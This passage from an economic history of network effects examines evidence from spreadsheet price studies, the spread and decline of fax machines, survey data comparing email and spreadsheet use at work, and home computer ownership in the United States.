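The database premium is weaker evidence than the Lotus premium because much of the feature's value is standalone. A manager who can load figures from the company's mainframe benefits even if nobody else has a spreadsheet.

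The Lotus premium has a similar problem, because people may have wanted to keep using their own old files. Gandal argues that the market grew too fast in these years for such switching costs to have mattered much. That argument works for first-time buyers but is weaker for a firm that already used 1-2-3 and was buying copies for additional staff. Part of the premium may reflect such firms' own past choices rather than the number of users elsewhere.

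Brynjolfsson and Kemerer (1996), in *Network Externalities in Microcomputer Software*, measured popularity directly. In their sample of spreadsheets from 1987 to 1992, a 1 percent larger installed base was associated with a 0.75 percent higher price. If that relationship held over a wide range, a product with twice the users would have cost about 68 percent more. Products with Lotus's menu system cost 46 percent more on average. Both studies found that the price of a spreadsheet with given features fell by about 15 percent a year.

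The installed-base estimate is probably the less reliable of the two. A program that is better in ways the regression does not measure, such as having fewer faults, will attract more users and sell at a higher price, even without network effects. Pricing strategy could distort the estimate in the opposite direction, because a firm may sell cheaply to build its user base. Brynjolfsson and Kemerer warn that strategic pricing limits the method, and that their exact estimates depend on the sample and the form of the equation.

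Mayo and Young, whose thesis Brynjolfsson and Kemerer supervised, split their data into three periods. The table shows how much each characteristic added to the list price, in 1987 dollars.

| Characteristic | 1985–87 | 1988–90 | 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Lotus | $313 | $118 | $25* |
| Lotus-style menus | −$7* | $117 | $75* |
| Screen shows the page as it will print | −$100* | $50* | $152 |

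*Not statistically different from zero at the 5 percent level.

The premium for Lotus-style menus appeared only after 1-2-3 had become the standard, which is what a network effect would produce. It weakened after Windows spread. Mayo and Young suggest that Windows gave programs from different makers similar menus, so people no longer needed Lotus's menus to find their way around. The samples are small, with 34 to 52 observations in each period, so the estimates are rough.

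*Major Markets* offers evidence against strong network effects. If buyers prefer whatever is already popular, a challenger should gain share slowly at first and then quickly once it passes a tipping point. Excel instead gained share at a fairly steady rate, and 1-2-3 lost share at a similar rate. The chapter concludes that network effects either mattered little here or worked in a more complicated way than tipping suggests.

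Compatibility could reconcile this with the price premiums. In Mayo and Young's sample, 23 percent of products could exchange files with 1-2-3 in 1985, and all could from 1989. By then, someone who bought Excel could still read a colleague's 1-2-3 file. A product that couldn't exchange files would have sold at a discount, but buyers could choose on quality among those that could.

### Which brand, or whether to buy at all

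Network effects can influence which spreadsheet people choose, how many people use one at all, and how soon. The price studies are mainly evidence about the choice of brand, because they compare products on sale in the same years and don't compare buying a spreadsheet with going without one. Gandal's 93 percent premium could arise even if exactly the same people would have bought a spreadsheet without network effects and only the brands would have differed.

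Mayo and Young also tried to explain how many copies each product sold. A product with a 1 percent larger installed base sold about 0.18 percent more copies, but higher prices also seemed to increase sales. They took the odd price result as a sign that their method could not separate demand from supply. Their equation also concerns individual products, so a large installed base may have helped 1-2-3 take customers from its rivals without increasing the total number of spreadsheet buyers.

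The switch from VisiCalc to 1-2-3 provides a rough check on whether fear of choosing the losing brand held back spreadsheet adoption. If it had, many buyers would have waited, and spending on spreadsheets would have stalled. Fylstra recalls paying VisiCalc's developers about $1 million a month at the peak, under a royalty of 35.7 percent, which implies sales of about $2.8 million a month. Lotus averaged $13 million a month in its second year. Even if VisiCalc's sales had fallen to nothing by then, spending on spreadsheets had grown more than fourfold. The price of the leading program had roughly doubled, so the number of copies sold had probably more than doubled too. Some buyers may still have held back, but the market kept growing. That makes sense for a product that is worth its price to one person working alone, since even a buyer who picked the losing brand had a working spreadsheet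 in the meantime.

Shared files and trained colleagues probably brought in some people who would not otherwise have used a spreadsheet. This network value added to what the program was worth to its first owner, as in the y(1 + n) case of the worked example, so it could only have raised adoption. If spreadsheets still stopped well short of universal use among office workers, a complete absence of network effects could not be the reason. More likely, many jobs involved little calculation, and being able to open a colleague's budget did not give people enough reason to use a spreadsheet.

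## The fax machine

Fax is older than the telephone. The Scottish engineer Alexander Bain patented a way of sending images over a telegraph line in 1843, and a commercial service opened between Lyon and Paris in 1863. *The pattern of development and diffusion of breakthrough communication technologies* (Ortt and Schoormans, 2004) dates the takeoff of fax to about a century later. A machine that is almost useless unless other people have one should spread slowly at first, but a century is too long for a lack of other users to be the main explanation. For most of that time, fax was too expensive and unreliable to be worth buying, however many other people had it.

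### A century of small networks

The main technical difficulty was keeping the receiving stylus exactly in step with the sender's as it moved across the paper. *Faxed* (Fox, 2020), a summary of the historian Jonathan Coopersmith's book of that name, describes a few newspapers and photo agencies sending pictures this way by the mid-1930s. In 1940 there were still fewer than a thousand transmitters and receivers. Sending a picture across the Atlantic could cost tens of dollars, and telex, which linked typewriter-like terminals, was far cheaper for a short message.

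The companies that did buy fax machines formed tiny networks. ETHW's *International Standardization of G3 Facsimile, 1980*, a page on an engineering history wiki, reports that they bought matched sets to link their own sites and had little interest in reaching other firms. This contradicts Economides and Himmelberg's prediction that nobody would observe a small network. In their model, every new member is equally useful to everyone, but a company with a factory and a head office gets most of what it wants from two machines. These buyers were more like Rohlfs's example of two pairs of people, in which each person only wants to talk to their partner.

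Manufacturers then designed their products around these closed groups. Fox describes vendors who deliberately made their machines incompatible with rivals' machines because they believed customers did not want to reach outsiders. Xerox leased out fax machines and charged for paper, as it did with copiers, but fax customers used too little paper for this to be profitable. Technology and Society's *Faxed*, a review of Coopersmith's book, adds that by 1965 the analog machines on sale were generally two decades out of date. As with telex and cable, each buyer joined only part of the total network, so most owners gained little as the number of machines grew.

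### A common standard

The CCITT, an international committee on telephone and telegraph equipment, tried three times to make fax machines compatible. Machines built to its Group 1 standard of 1968 took six minutes to send a page, according to Rosch's *Group Standards*. Group 2 (1976) halved that time, and Group 3 (1980) cut it to about one minute.

Few people ever used Group 1 to communicate, so a standard was not enough on its own. Group 3 machines were digital and saved time by encoding each line of a page partly as its differences from the line above. Two Japanese telephone companies had developed this method. ETHW reports that patent rights were the biggest obstacle to agreement until the Japanese delegates offered theirs free of charge.

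Japanese firms had a particular reason to want fax, because telex, the cheap substitute that American and European firms already had, could not carry Japanese characters. Ortt and Schoormans date fax's takeoff to around 1960 in Japan and around 1970 in Europe. The Japanese date looks early, since the Engineering and Technology History Wiki describes a market of few companies before the Group 2 fax standard. Either way, how soon a networked technology takes off depends on the alternatives as well as on the number of users.

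As Rosch writes, the explosive growth of fax began only after the CCITT had set its standards. The Group 3 standard allowed any machine to reach any other, but it also cut the time needed to send a page to a sixth of what Group 1 took. Because callers paid for long-distance calls by the minute, the telephone bill for each page also fell by about five sixths. The lower bill would have attracted firms that only ever faxed their own branches, so not all of the growth after 1980 is evidence of network effects.

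### The American boom

Economides and Himmelberg collected fax machine prices and sales in the United States up to 1992. The average price was more than $2,000 in the early 1980s, about $500 by 1985 and about $250 by 1987. Demand grew by roughly 20 percent a year in the first half of the decade, grew faster in 1986, and then more than doubled in both 1987 and 1988. A Tech Monitor report gives similar growth for 1987, citing estimates by the consultancy CAP International. The table uses CAP's figures for machines installed in 1986 and 1987, and its other figures are from Economides and Himmelberg.

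| Year | Average price | New machines | Machines in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | About $2,000 | Growing about 20% a year | No figure |
| 1983 | Falling quickly | Growing about 20% a year | Under 1 million |
| 1985 | About $500 | Growing about 20% a year | No figure |
| 1986 | No figure | 190,000 | No figure |
| 1987 | About $250 | 460,000 | No figure |
| 1988 | No figure | More than double 1987 | No figure |
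| 1991 | No figure | No figure | Over 10 million |
| 1992 | No figure | No figure | About 7.6 million |

The drop of a quarter between the last two rows cannot be real, because sales were strong that year. The two figures come from different parts of the same paper. The lower one assumes that owners scrap 13.3 percent of machines each year, and the higher one may count every machine ever sold.

Fax machines took off in 1986 or 1987, six or seven years after the Group 3 standard. Pocket calculators took two years at most and spreadsheets two to five, so the order fits the claim that single-user tools spread faster. Price surely explains part of the delay, as it did for the $2,500 desktop calculators of 1964. But calculator sales reached the millions while prices were still falling fast, whereas fax prices had already fallen by three quarters by 1985 without a boom. Once fax took off, people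 in the industry underestimated its growth. CAP expected growth of 50 to 100 percent in 1988, and installations of about a million a year from the early 1990s. If Americans really had more than 10 million machines by 1991, they must have bought about 2 million a year from 1988 on.

### Estimating the network effect

Economides and Himmelberg argue that the boom came two years after the steepest price cuts because buyers were responding to the growing number of other machines and to the growth they expected. To measure this effect, they estimated how prices and incomes alone would have shaped demand and attributed the remaining growth to the number of machines already in use.

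Their first step was to replace the price with the cost of buying now instead of a year later:

cost of buying now = 0.2 × price + expected fall in price over the year

At an assumed discount rate of 0.2, buying a $2,000 machine immediately instead of waiting a year cost $900 when the price was falling by $500 a year. For a $250 machine with a steady price, it cost $50. The price had fallen to an eighth of its old level, but the cost of buying immediately had fallen to an eighteenth. Falling prices can therefore explain some of the delay without a network effect, and they gave calculator buyers the same reason to wait.

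The second step was to describe what a fax machine is worth to a person:

value = A × (income)^γ × (last year's installed base)^α

The exponent α measures the strength of the network effect. Economides and Himmelberg treated fax as a pure network good. They argued that, although most buyers were firms, a firm's demand comes from its employees, and that better-paid office workers have more use for a fax.

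A person buys when the value is at least the cost of buying now. If the richest tenth of potential users have machines, the least keen buyer stands at the 90th percentile of income. Economides and Himmelberg could therefore use survey data on American incomes to turn each year's installed base into the income of that last buyer. They then estimated

log of the last buyer's income = constant + b₁ × log of the cost of buying now + b₂ × log of last year's installed base

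In the basic version, b₁ is 0.118 and b₂ is −0.582. Both signs make sense, since a higher cost restricts fax to richer people and a larger network draws in poorer ones. The equation explains about 90 percent of the variation.

The implied network effect is too large to believe. In the model, α equals −b₂/b₁, which is 4.9 here and between 3.6 and 6.2 across all versions. If each new machine added the same value to a network, α would be 1, and doubling the network would double the value of a fax machine. With α at 4.9, doubling the network makes each machine worth about 30 times as much. Economides and Himmelberg's own theory assumes that α is below 1. They call the estimates "somewhat troubling if taken at face value" and report that another version of the price term reduces α to 2.5, at which doubling the network would still multiply the value almost sixfold.

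The income exponent γ is just as odd. It is 1 divided by b₁, or about 8.5, so a person with a 10 percent higher income would value a fax more than twice as much. Both exponents are large because b₁ is small. Errors in the price term would tend to make b₁ too small, and they are likely because the term relies on guesses about the discount rate and the prices buyers expected. The true network effect is therefore probably weaker than the estimate.

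The data also include at most 15 yearly observations, and Economides and Himmelberg warn that their standard errors are "grossly misleading" in such a small sample. Price and installed base each moved steadily in one direction for most of the period, which makes their effects hard to separate. The calculation needs a ceiling, which they set at 20 million machines, or one for every five workers. They report that other ceilings gave similar results.

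A more basic problem is that last year's installed base would help to predict this year's even for a single-user tool. Most of the machines in place this year were there last year, and owners spread the word even to buyers who don't want to contact them. Improvements in the machines could have the same effect. Economides and Himmelberg added a time trend to allow for such changes and found little difference, but a straight trend can't capture news that spreads through owners. Running the same calculation on pocket calculators, which have no network effect, would test this, but their sales records are too patchy.

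Fax nevertheless became the textbook example of critical mass. Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Network Effects*, reprint the price and sales chart and explain that demand stayed small for so long because so few people had machines. In their account, a falling price only lowers the tipping point, and sales jump when a chance increase in users passes it. This would explain the delay between the price cuts and the boom, but so would buyers being slow to react.

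### A second estimate, from telex

Telex is a better-documented test of the same idea. Cabral and Leite (1992) studied the Portuguese telex network from 1962 to 1987, using data on the number of terminals, the waiting list, charges and minutes of domestic use.

They found that a 10 percent larger network was associated with 1.6 percent more use per terminal, which suggests a network effect by Cabral's intensity test. The number of subscribers also rose in response to a 10 percent increase in network size, by 0.7 percent in the short run and 15.9 percent in the long run.

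A long-run response that strong means the network could have had two stable sizes, one small and one large. Demand rose sharply in the late 1970s, and Cabral and Leite suggest that this was the network moving from the small size to the large one. They put the critical mass at about 20 percent of the number of adopters in 1987. If they are right, a temporary subsidy, which Rohlfs had proposed for new services, might have made the move happen sooner.

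The estimate is fragile because one coefficient in the subscriber equation came out above 1, which would rule out any finite long-run effect, so Cabral and Leite had to assume lower values to calculate one. The jump may also have other causes. It followed the 1974 revolution and two years of instability, although the trend still changes when those years are excluded. Foreign trade had a significant effect on demand, which suggests that some firms joined to reach customers abroad rather than other Portuguese subscribers. Cabral and Leite conclude only that the critical-mass explanation remains a valid possibility.

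The researchers ended their data in 1987 because they believed the arrival of fax had changed the market in 1988. The older technology had been growing for at least 25 years and had strong network effects, but it now faced a rival that could send drawings and signatures over an ordinary telephone line.

### Where fax stopped

Twelve years later, fax was common in American workplaces and rare in homes. Kawamoto, Koomey and colleagues (2001) estimate in *Electricity Used by Office Equipment and Network Equipment in the U.S.* that there were 28 million machines at the end of 1999, well above the calibration's ceiling of 20 million. Of these, about 19 million were in commercial buildings, 2.7 million in industry and 6.3 million in homes.

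The workplace total comes to roughly one machine for every six workers. A whole department can share a fax machine, so most offices could still have had access to one. The number of machines isn't enough to work out what share of firms had one.

The home figure is easier to interpret, since 6.3 million machines among about 100 million American households means that only about one home in 16 had one. The Energy Information Administration's survey for 2001 gives a higher figure of 23.6 million households that could fax from home, but for 53 percent of them the fax was a feature of a computer printer. That leaves about 11 million homes, or one in ten, with a separate machine. Calculators had reached roughly one per household about 20 years earlier. In homes, then, the single-user tool had the higher ceiling, which is the reverse of the claim that networked technologies have higher ceilings.

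Families with almost no documents to send probably had little reason to buy a fax machine, even with 28 million machines on the network. They could already telephone their friends, and they could send the occasional fax from a copy shop, since copy shops had added fax machines by the early 1980s. In offices, strong network effects could produce wide adoption because so many firms had documents to exchange.

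### How fax declined

Consumer Watchdog's *The Fax Machine*, a reposted news article, quotes a former product manager at the office equipment maker Konica, who recalls that expensive consultants were already saying in the mid-1990s that email would make the fax obsolete. Fax shipments kept rising until 2001, according to *Total Office Equipment Shipments (Millions) and ENERGY STAR Market Share* (2012) in the US Energy Department's Buildings Energy Data Book.

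| Year | Fax machines shipped (millions) | Multifunction devices shipped (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 1999 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 2001 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 2003 | 4.5 | 13.2 |
| 2005 | 3.8 | 17.1 |
| 2007 | 3.9 | 21.2 |
| 2010 | 3.7 | 20.2 |

The earliest figures in this series are probably too low. It gives only 1.3 million fax machines for 1995, which is hard to reconcile with a stock of 28 million four years later.

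Fax lasted longer than predicted partly because it was easy to use. Personal computers could send faxes through a modem from the late 1980s, and Fox reports that fax modems were outselling fax machines by 1994. But the software was awkward and did not work with every modem. Email programs of the time handled attachments badly, and document formats were often proprietary. The fax machine lost this advantage in the late 1990s, as the web spread. *Analysis of Commercial Miscellaneous Electric Loads* (Ratafia-Brown, Kobylarek and colleagues, 2017) attributes the later decline to PDF files sent by email, electronic signatures, more secure ways of sending data, and multifunction devices that combine a printer with a scanner, copier or fax.

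Thean (2016), in *Reading Room*, a profile of Coopersmith, calls the fax all but obsolete by 2010, although manufacturers still shipped 3.7 million machines that year. Ratafia-Brown and colleagues estimate that commercial buildings had only 90,000 stand-alone machines in 2012, including about 200 in hospitals. That estimate is almost certainly far too low, given the shipments and Fox's account of medicine as one of the fields where fax survived longest.

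In the worked example, a pure network good could lose all its users within a few rounds. Fax shipments instead fell by nearly half between 2001 and 2005 and then levelled off. Multifunction devices probably limited the decline, because someone who replaced a fax machine with a printer that could also fax was still reachable, so the network shrank much less than sales of fax machines did. Ownership of these devices is also a poor measure of use, since many people who bought one for printing may never have sent a fax.

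Fax also survived among groups of users who mainly needed to reach one another. In medicine and law, a faxed copy of a handwritten signature had an authority that a digital document lacked. A clinic could not easily give up its machine while the hospitals and pharmacies it dealt with still relied on theirs, even after most other offices had moved to email.

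## Email, compared with spreadsheets in the same workplaces

Calculators, spreadsheets and fax machines went on sale in different decades, at different prices and to different buyers, so network effects are one of many possible reasons they spread differently. Email and spreadsheets make a closer comparison. By the 1990s many American office workers could use either on the computer already on their desk, and government interviewers asked the same people about both.

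If network effects work as the theory suggests, email should have spread more slowly than spreadsheets in ordinary offices at first, then faster, and it may have ended up with more users.

### From research networks to the internet

The earliest email, in the 1960s, was between people who shared one large computer through separate terminals. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, sent a message between two computers on the ARPANET, a network funded by the US Defense Department so that researchers could use each other's machines. Within a few years email made up most of the ARPANET's traffic.

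Email started easily there because the researchers already had accounts on a network somebody else had paid for, so trying it cost them little. In the worked example, the critical mass is only about 1 percent of the population at a price of 0.01. The researchers were also a small group with a lot to say to one another, much like the groups Rohlfs thought a seller should start with.

Ordinary offices had to buy email systems. In the early 1980s, IBM sold PROFS for its mainframes and Digital Equipment sold ALL-IN-1 for its own smaller machines. Other firms later sold mail programs for networks of personal computers. Each system generally carried messages only between its own users, so two departments in the same company could be unable to email each other if they used different ones. The public service MCI Mail, which opened in 1983, began with much the same limit.

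This looks like the market for fax machines before 1980, when companies bought matched sets to link their own sites. Email had an advantage, though, because an employer that installed a mail system could give a whole department mailboxes on the same day. Nobody had to guess whether colleagues would join, so the coordination problem that Rohlfs described hardly arose within firms, but it remained between them.

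The CCITT, the committee behind the fax standards, published a standard for linking mail systems in 1984. The internet, which grew out of the ARPANET, already had a simpler standard, which prevailed. MCI Mail connected to the internet in 1989, other commercial services followed, and businesses joined in large numbers from the mid-1990s.

Even then, much office email probably stayed within the workplace. Kominski and Newburger (1999), in *Access Denied*, report that among Americans who used a computer at work in 1997, 47 percent used email there but only 17 percent used the internet. At least 30 of every 47 email users, then, did not count themselves as internet users. Some of them may have sent messages over the internet without realizing it, but many must have written mainly to colleagues.

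### Everyone or nobody

Lynne Markus argued in *Toward a "Critical Mass" Theory of Interactive Media* (1987) that use of an interactive medium tends either to spread to everyone in a community or to die out. By interactive media she meant those that let people reply to messages as well as receive them, such as the telephone and email.

She argues that email differs from the usual account of diffusion, in which early adopters influence late ones but not the reverse. A farmer who planted hybrid corn in its first year lost nothing if the neighbours never did. With email, late adopters also affect early ones, because people who join first and get no replies may stop checking their mailboxes, which makes email less useful to those who remain.

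According to Markus, people want universal access from such a medium, meaning that they can reach everyone in the community through it. Universal access resembles a public good, because no one can get it alone and it lasts only while nearly everybody keeps using their own mailbox. If too few people take part, the early users give up and use falls to nothing. Once enough people take part, staying out inconveniences both the person who does so and everyone who has to reach them some other way. Markus expected the outcome to depend partly on how much effort the medium takes, and on whether a few people with a strong interest and the means to act on it are willing to start.

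Her conclusion goes further than the worked example, in which the least interested people never adopt even a successful network good. It also depends on what counts as a community. When only one of Rohlfs's two pairs subscribes, half the population has the service, but in each pair either both people have it or neither does. An office can also remain partly on email for a long time if somebody prints messages for the people who don't read it.

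If the relevant community is the workplace, national figures can't test Markus's claim. A country where 40 percent of computer users have email could be made up of offices where everyone uses it and offices where nobody does, or of offices that are all at 40 percent, and only the first pattern fits the claim. Spreadsheet use can stay at 40 percent in every office indefinitely, because a spreadsheet is just as useful to the accountant if the receptionist never opens one.

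### The same workers, asked about both

The US government calculates the unemployment rate from the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey. In October of 1984, 1989, 1993 and 1997, the survey included additional questions about computers. The sample was about 50,000 households, so differences of two or three percentage points across the whole workforce are unlikely to be due to chance.

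*Computer Use in the United States* (Kominski 1991) reports that 24.6 percent of employed adults used a computer at work in 1984 and 36.8 percent in 1989, so neither email nor spreadsheets could have reached a larger share of workers in those years. Of the tasks people did on work computers in 1989, email was associated with the highest pay, probably because senior executives used it.

In 1993, 16.5 percent of all workers used a computer on the job for spreadsheets or other analysis, and 17.7 percent used one for email or electronic bulletin boards. Both shares are calculated from NCES's *Percent of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* (1997), which gives the share of workers who used a computer on the job and the share of those users who did each task. For example, 45.8 percent of workers used a computer and 36.1 percent of those used it for spreadsheets or other analysis, and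 multiplying the two gives 16.5 percent. Later editions have the figures for 1997, 2001 (published in 2003) and 2003 (published in 2007 as *Percentage of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers*).

| Year | Workers using a computer | Spreadsheets | Email | Word processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 45.8% | 16.5%, with other analysis | 17.7%, with bulletin boards | 20.3% |
| 1997 | 49.8% | 20.4%, with other analysis | 23.4% | 28.4% |
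| 2001 | 54.2% | 33.9%, with databases | 39.1%, with any internet use | 36.4%, with desktop publishing |
| 2003 | 56.1% | 36.1%, with databases | 42.3%, with any internet use or instant messaging | 38.0%, with desktop publishing |

Email was slightly ahead of "analysis" in 1993, and its lead had grown a little by 1997. The gap between email and spreadsheets is wider than the table shows, because "analysis" covers much besides spreadsheets. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Purpose of Computer Use at Work by People 18 Years and Over* (1999) lists spreadsheets separately for 1997, at 32.4 percent of computer users. That is about 16 percent of all workers, compared with 23 percent for email. If spreadsheets made up the same share of the combined category in 1993, about 13 percent of workers used them that year.

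Roughly 21 million American workers used a spreadsheet in 1997, and 30 million used email. The 1993 total for spreadsheets was only about 18 million, even with other analysis included. Campbell-Kelly's estimate that spreadsheets had tens of millions of users by the end of the 1980s therefore looks too high for American workplaces.

The figures are weak evidence of which tool took off sooner, since both had already spread widely by 1993. Spreadsheets took 14 years from the release of VisiCalc to reach about 13 percent of workers. Email took 22 years from Tomlinson's message to reach 18 percent, which would fit the claim that networked technologies start more slowly. But hardly any office worker could have had email in the 1970s, and the commercial office systems date from the early 1980s. Counted from then, email took no longer than the spreadsheet. The result depends on the starting date,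 and there is no neutral way to choose one.

The growth between 1993 and 1997 is more informative. The share of all workers using email rose by 32 percent, and the share using spreadsheets or other analysis rose by 23 percent. Part of both increases came from more workers having computers. Among workers who had a computer, the share using email rose by 21 percent and the share using spreadsheets or other analysis rose by 13 percent. So email grew faster after takeoff, as the theory predicts for a product with network effects.

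Word processing, which nearly every desk job had some use for, casts doubt on that explanation. Kominski and Newburger group it with spreadsheets as a task that generally requires a single user, yet it had more users than email in the same offices in both years. The share of all workers using it also grew faster over those four years, by 40 percent.

The share of computer users who did bookkeeping, invoicing or inventory work rose from 45 percent in 1993 to 66 percent in 1997. It is hard to believe that office work changed that much. The categories were probably drawn differently in the two years, and a similar change may have raised the figure for word processing. Comparing tools within one year is therefore safer than comparing one tool across years.

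### The jump after 1997

Between 1997 and 2001, the spreadsheet figure in the table rises by 13 percentage points and the email figure by 16, but the survey questions also changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002) lists the new questions, which include "Do you use spreadsheets or databases?" and "Do you connect to the Internet or use e-mail?" By 2003, the second question also mentioned instant messaging, according to the Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005).

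The 1997 data allow a rough estimate of how much the new wording added. That year 32.4 percent of computer users worked with spreadsheets and 34.1 percent with databases. The combined group was therefore between 34.1 percent of computer users, if every spreadsheet user also used a database, and 66.5 percent, if nobody used both. That is 17 to 33 percent of all workers. The top of this range is almost as high as the 2001 figure, so the new wording alone could in principle explain nearly all of the rise.

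People who use spreadsheets are more likely than average to use databases too. The share of workers using either or both in 1997 was therefore probably lower than the figure of about 28 percent that would apply if the two were unrelated. That suggests real growth of at least 6 points by 2001, but it is impossible to say how much of it was in spreadsheets.

The same calculation for email gives a different answer. Among people who used a computer at work in 1997, 17 percent used the internet there and 47 percent used email. Even if no one used both, these groups made up only 32 percent of all workers. In 2001, 39 percent of workers used one or the other. At least 7 points of the increase must therefore be real, and probably a good deal more, since most people who used the internet at work presumably used email too.

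But real growth in this combined category isn't necessarily growth in email. Someone who looked up a supplier's website and never wrote a message would have answered yes in 2001. The web is useful even to a person whose colleagues don't use it. Its network effects are mainly indirect, because its value depends on how many organizations publish on it. By 2001 the survey no longer had a separate measure of email, the networked technology in this comparison.

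NTIA's *The Digital Workplace*, a report chapter from the US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, reports that 26.1 percent of employed people aged 25 and over used the internet or email at work in August 2000, and 41.7 percent in September 2001. The 1997 tables imply that about 25 percent of the same age group already used email at work. Taken literally, these figures mean that use barely changed in the three years of the internet boom, then rose by more than half in 13 months. NTIA calls the growth vigorous, and notes that the surveys worded their internet questions differently. That difference probably explains much of the sudden rise.

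The survey questions were nearly the same in 2001 and 2003, and growth between those years was modest. The share of workers using spreadsheets or databases rose about 2 percentage points, and the share using the internet or email rose about 3. Roughly half of each gain came from more workers having a computer.

### Who went without

Computer access explains more about who lacked these tools than anything specific to either tool. In 1997, about 77 percent of workers did not use email on the job, and two thirds of them had no computer there. In 2003, 58 percent neither used email nor went online at work, and three quarters of those had no computer there. Network effects did not help most of these workers, because a cook or a machine operator has little reason to want email at work even if every office worker has it.

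The next table shows the share of all workers in each type of occupation who used each tool. The 1997 columns count spreadsheets alone and combine the Census Bureau's figures with computer-use rates from NCES. The 2001 columns come from NTIA, cover people aged 25 and over, and use the merged categories.

| Occupation | Spreadsheets, 1997 | Email, 1997 | Spreadsheets or databases, 2001 | Internet or email, 2001 |
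|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | 32% | 44% | 57% | 67% |
| Technical, sales and administrative staff | 19% | 29% | 43% | 49% |
| Skilled production, craft and repair workers | 5% | 8% | 17% | 19% |
| Service workers | 2% | 5% | 12% | 14% |
| Machine operators and laborers | 2% | 4% | 9% | 9% |
| Farming, forestry and fishing workers | 3% | 2% | 13% | 15% |

Email had more users than spreadsheets in almost every occupation, but use varied far more between occupations than between the two tools. In 1997, managers and professionals were about 12 times as likely as laborers to use email and about 16 times as likely to use a spreadsheet.

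Farming was the exception in 1997. Among farm workers who used a computer at work, 35 percent used spreadsheets and 23 percent used email. The group is small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the same pattern appears in 1993. The pattern makes sense for people who keep accounts for a business and have few colleagues to write to. By 2001, when any use of the internet counted, the order had reversed.

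Education divided workers in much the same way. In 1997, about 12 percent of workers whose education ended with high school used email on the job, and 10 percent used spreadsheets or other analysis. Among workers with a master's degree, the shares were 50 and 42 percent. The gap between the tools was widest among workers with a doctorate or a professional degree such as law or medicine, 48 percent of whom used email and 35 percent spreadsheets or other analysis. This is perhaps because many doctors and lawyers need to write to people but have no budgets to model.

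The most educated computer users show the clearest sign that the two kinds of software had different ceilings. In 2003, 88 percent of computer users with a doctorate or professional degree went online or used email at work, and 69 percent used spreadsheets or databases. For people with a master's degree the figures were 90 and 74 percent, and for workers who had not finished high school they were 50 and 44 percent. Internet and email use reached nearly everyone in the jobs with the most reading and writing, while spreadsheet and database use levelled off lower. Part of that difference is due to the web, which attracted people who had no particular need for email.

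### Looking for all or nothing

Managers and clerical staff often work in the same offices, so Markus's argument suggests that their use of email should converge. Their use of spreadsheets should have no such tendency.

Among computer users in 1993, managers were about twice as likely as clerical staff to use spreadsheets or other analysis (55 percent against 28 percent). The gap was much smaller for email (49 percent against 38 percent). Email had spread further down the office hierarchy, to people who had less need for the typical single-user business program.

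Over the next four years, however, the email gap grew. Among people who used a computer at work, the share of managers using email rose to 61 percent, while the share of clerical staff barely moved, to 39 percent. Even in 2001, with web use included, the shares were 84 and 65 percent, so about a third of clerical workers with a computer at work neither wrote email nor went online. Some of them worked in places with few managers, and some employers may have given their data-entry staff a computer but no mailbox. Still, if email had to spread to everyone in an office or disappear, partial adoption should have been less common.

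Offices where only some people use email can evidently stay that way for years, perhaps because most messages pass between people who need to reach each other regularly. Universal access among managers is useful even if the rest of the building is not on the system, because managers can write to one another and walk across the room to ask a clerk for something. Markus's argument could then hold for a group like this but not for the whole office.

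College teachers come closer to the outcome she expected. Their community was on the internet earlier than most, and they correspond with colleagues at other institutions. The table gives the shares of college teachers with a computer at work who used it for each task, with the same category changes as before.

| Year | Spreadsheets | Email | Word processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 44% | 49% | 77% |
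| 1997 | 52% | 75% | 84% |
| 2001 | 73% | 94% | 92% |

The share of these teachers using email rose from half to three quarters in four years, while the wording of the email question changed little. Use of spreadsheets and other analysis rose only 8 points. By 2001, almost every college teacher with a computer at work used email or the internet.

Word processing had reached 92 percent by then too, and the 2-point difference is within the survey's margin of error. A single-user tool can therefore spread as widely as a networked technology in a group where nearly everyone has a use for it. College teachers write as part of their job, but most don't need to build a budget, which probably explains the spreadsheet's lower share more than its weaker network effects do.

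Another limitation is that the survey asked only whether people used each tool, not how often, so an accountant who spent the day in a spreadsheet counted the same as a manager who opened one once a quarter. The answers therefore can't be used for Cabral's test, which looks for network effects in how average use per adopter changes over time.

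## The home computer before and after the internet

The home computer began as a single-user tool and later became a networked technology. The first ready-assembled models went on sale in 1977, and for about 15 years most owners used them for writing, games and household accounts. During the 1990s the home computer became the usual way to reach email and the web. The survey that asked workers about email also asked households about computers before and after this change.

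### Ownership from 1984 to 2003

*Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (Day, Janus and Davis, 2005) brings the eight surveys together. Consecutive surveys were 13 months to five years apart, so the last column gives each rise as a yearly average.

| Survey | Households with a computer | Households with internet access | Average yearly gain in computer ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1984 | 8.2% | Not asked | |
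| October 1989 | 15.0% | Not asked | 1.4 points |
| October 1993 | 22.8% | Not asked | 2.0 points |
| October 1997 | 36.6% | 18.0% | 3.5 points |
| December 1998 | 42.1% | 26.2% | 4.7 points |
| August 2000 | 51.0% | 41.5% | 5.3 points |
| September 2001 | 56.3% | 50.4% | 4.9 points |
| October 2003 | 61.8% | 54.7% | 2.6 points |

The home computer spread slowly for a single-user tool. Sixteen years after it went on sale, fewer than a quarter of households had one, whereas Americans had roughly one pocket calculator per household within a decade. Both products were useful even if nobody else owned one, but a home computer cost far more, and it was less obvious what a family would do with it.

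### What owners did with it

The data on uses in 1989 come from the Wall Street Journal's *Proportion of Households with Computers Hits 15%* (1991), the 1993 figures from *Access to and use of home computers*, the 1997 figures from the National Center for Education Statistics' *Percent of home computer users using specific applications, by selected characteristics* (2000), and the 2001 figures from the 2003 edition of the same table. The 1997 email figure combines separate rates for adults and children.

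| Use | 1989, adults only | 1993, all ages | 1997, all ages | 2001, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word processing | 62% | 53% | 61% | 55% |
| Games | 44% | 35% | 63% | 66% |
| School assignments | No figure | 28% | 30% | 26% |
| Internet | Not asked | Not asked | 45% | 83% |
| Email | No figure | 34%, doubtful | About 35% | 74% |

The 1993 email figure covers "communications", including bulletin boards. It is hard to believe because it implies that half of users aged 60 or older communicated by computer, when only a third of people that age with a home computer had a fax or modem. The dip in games that year probably also reflects a change in the questions.

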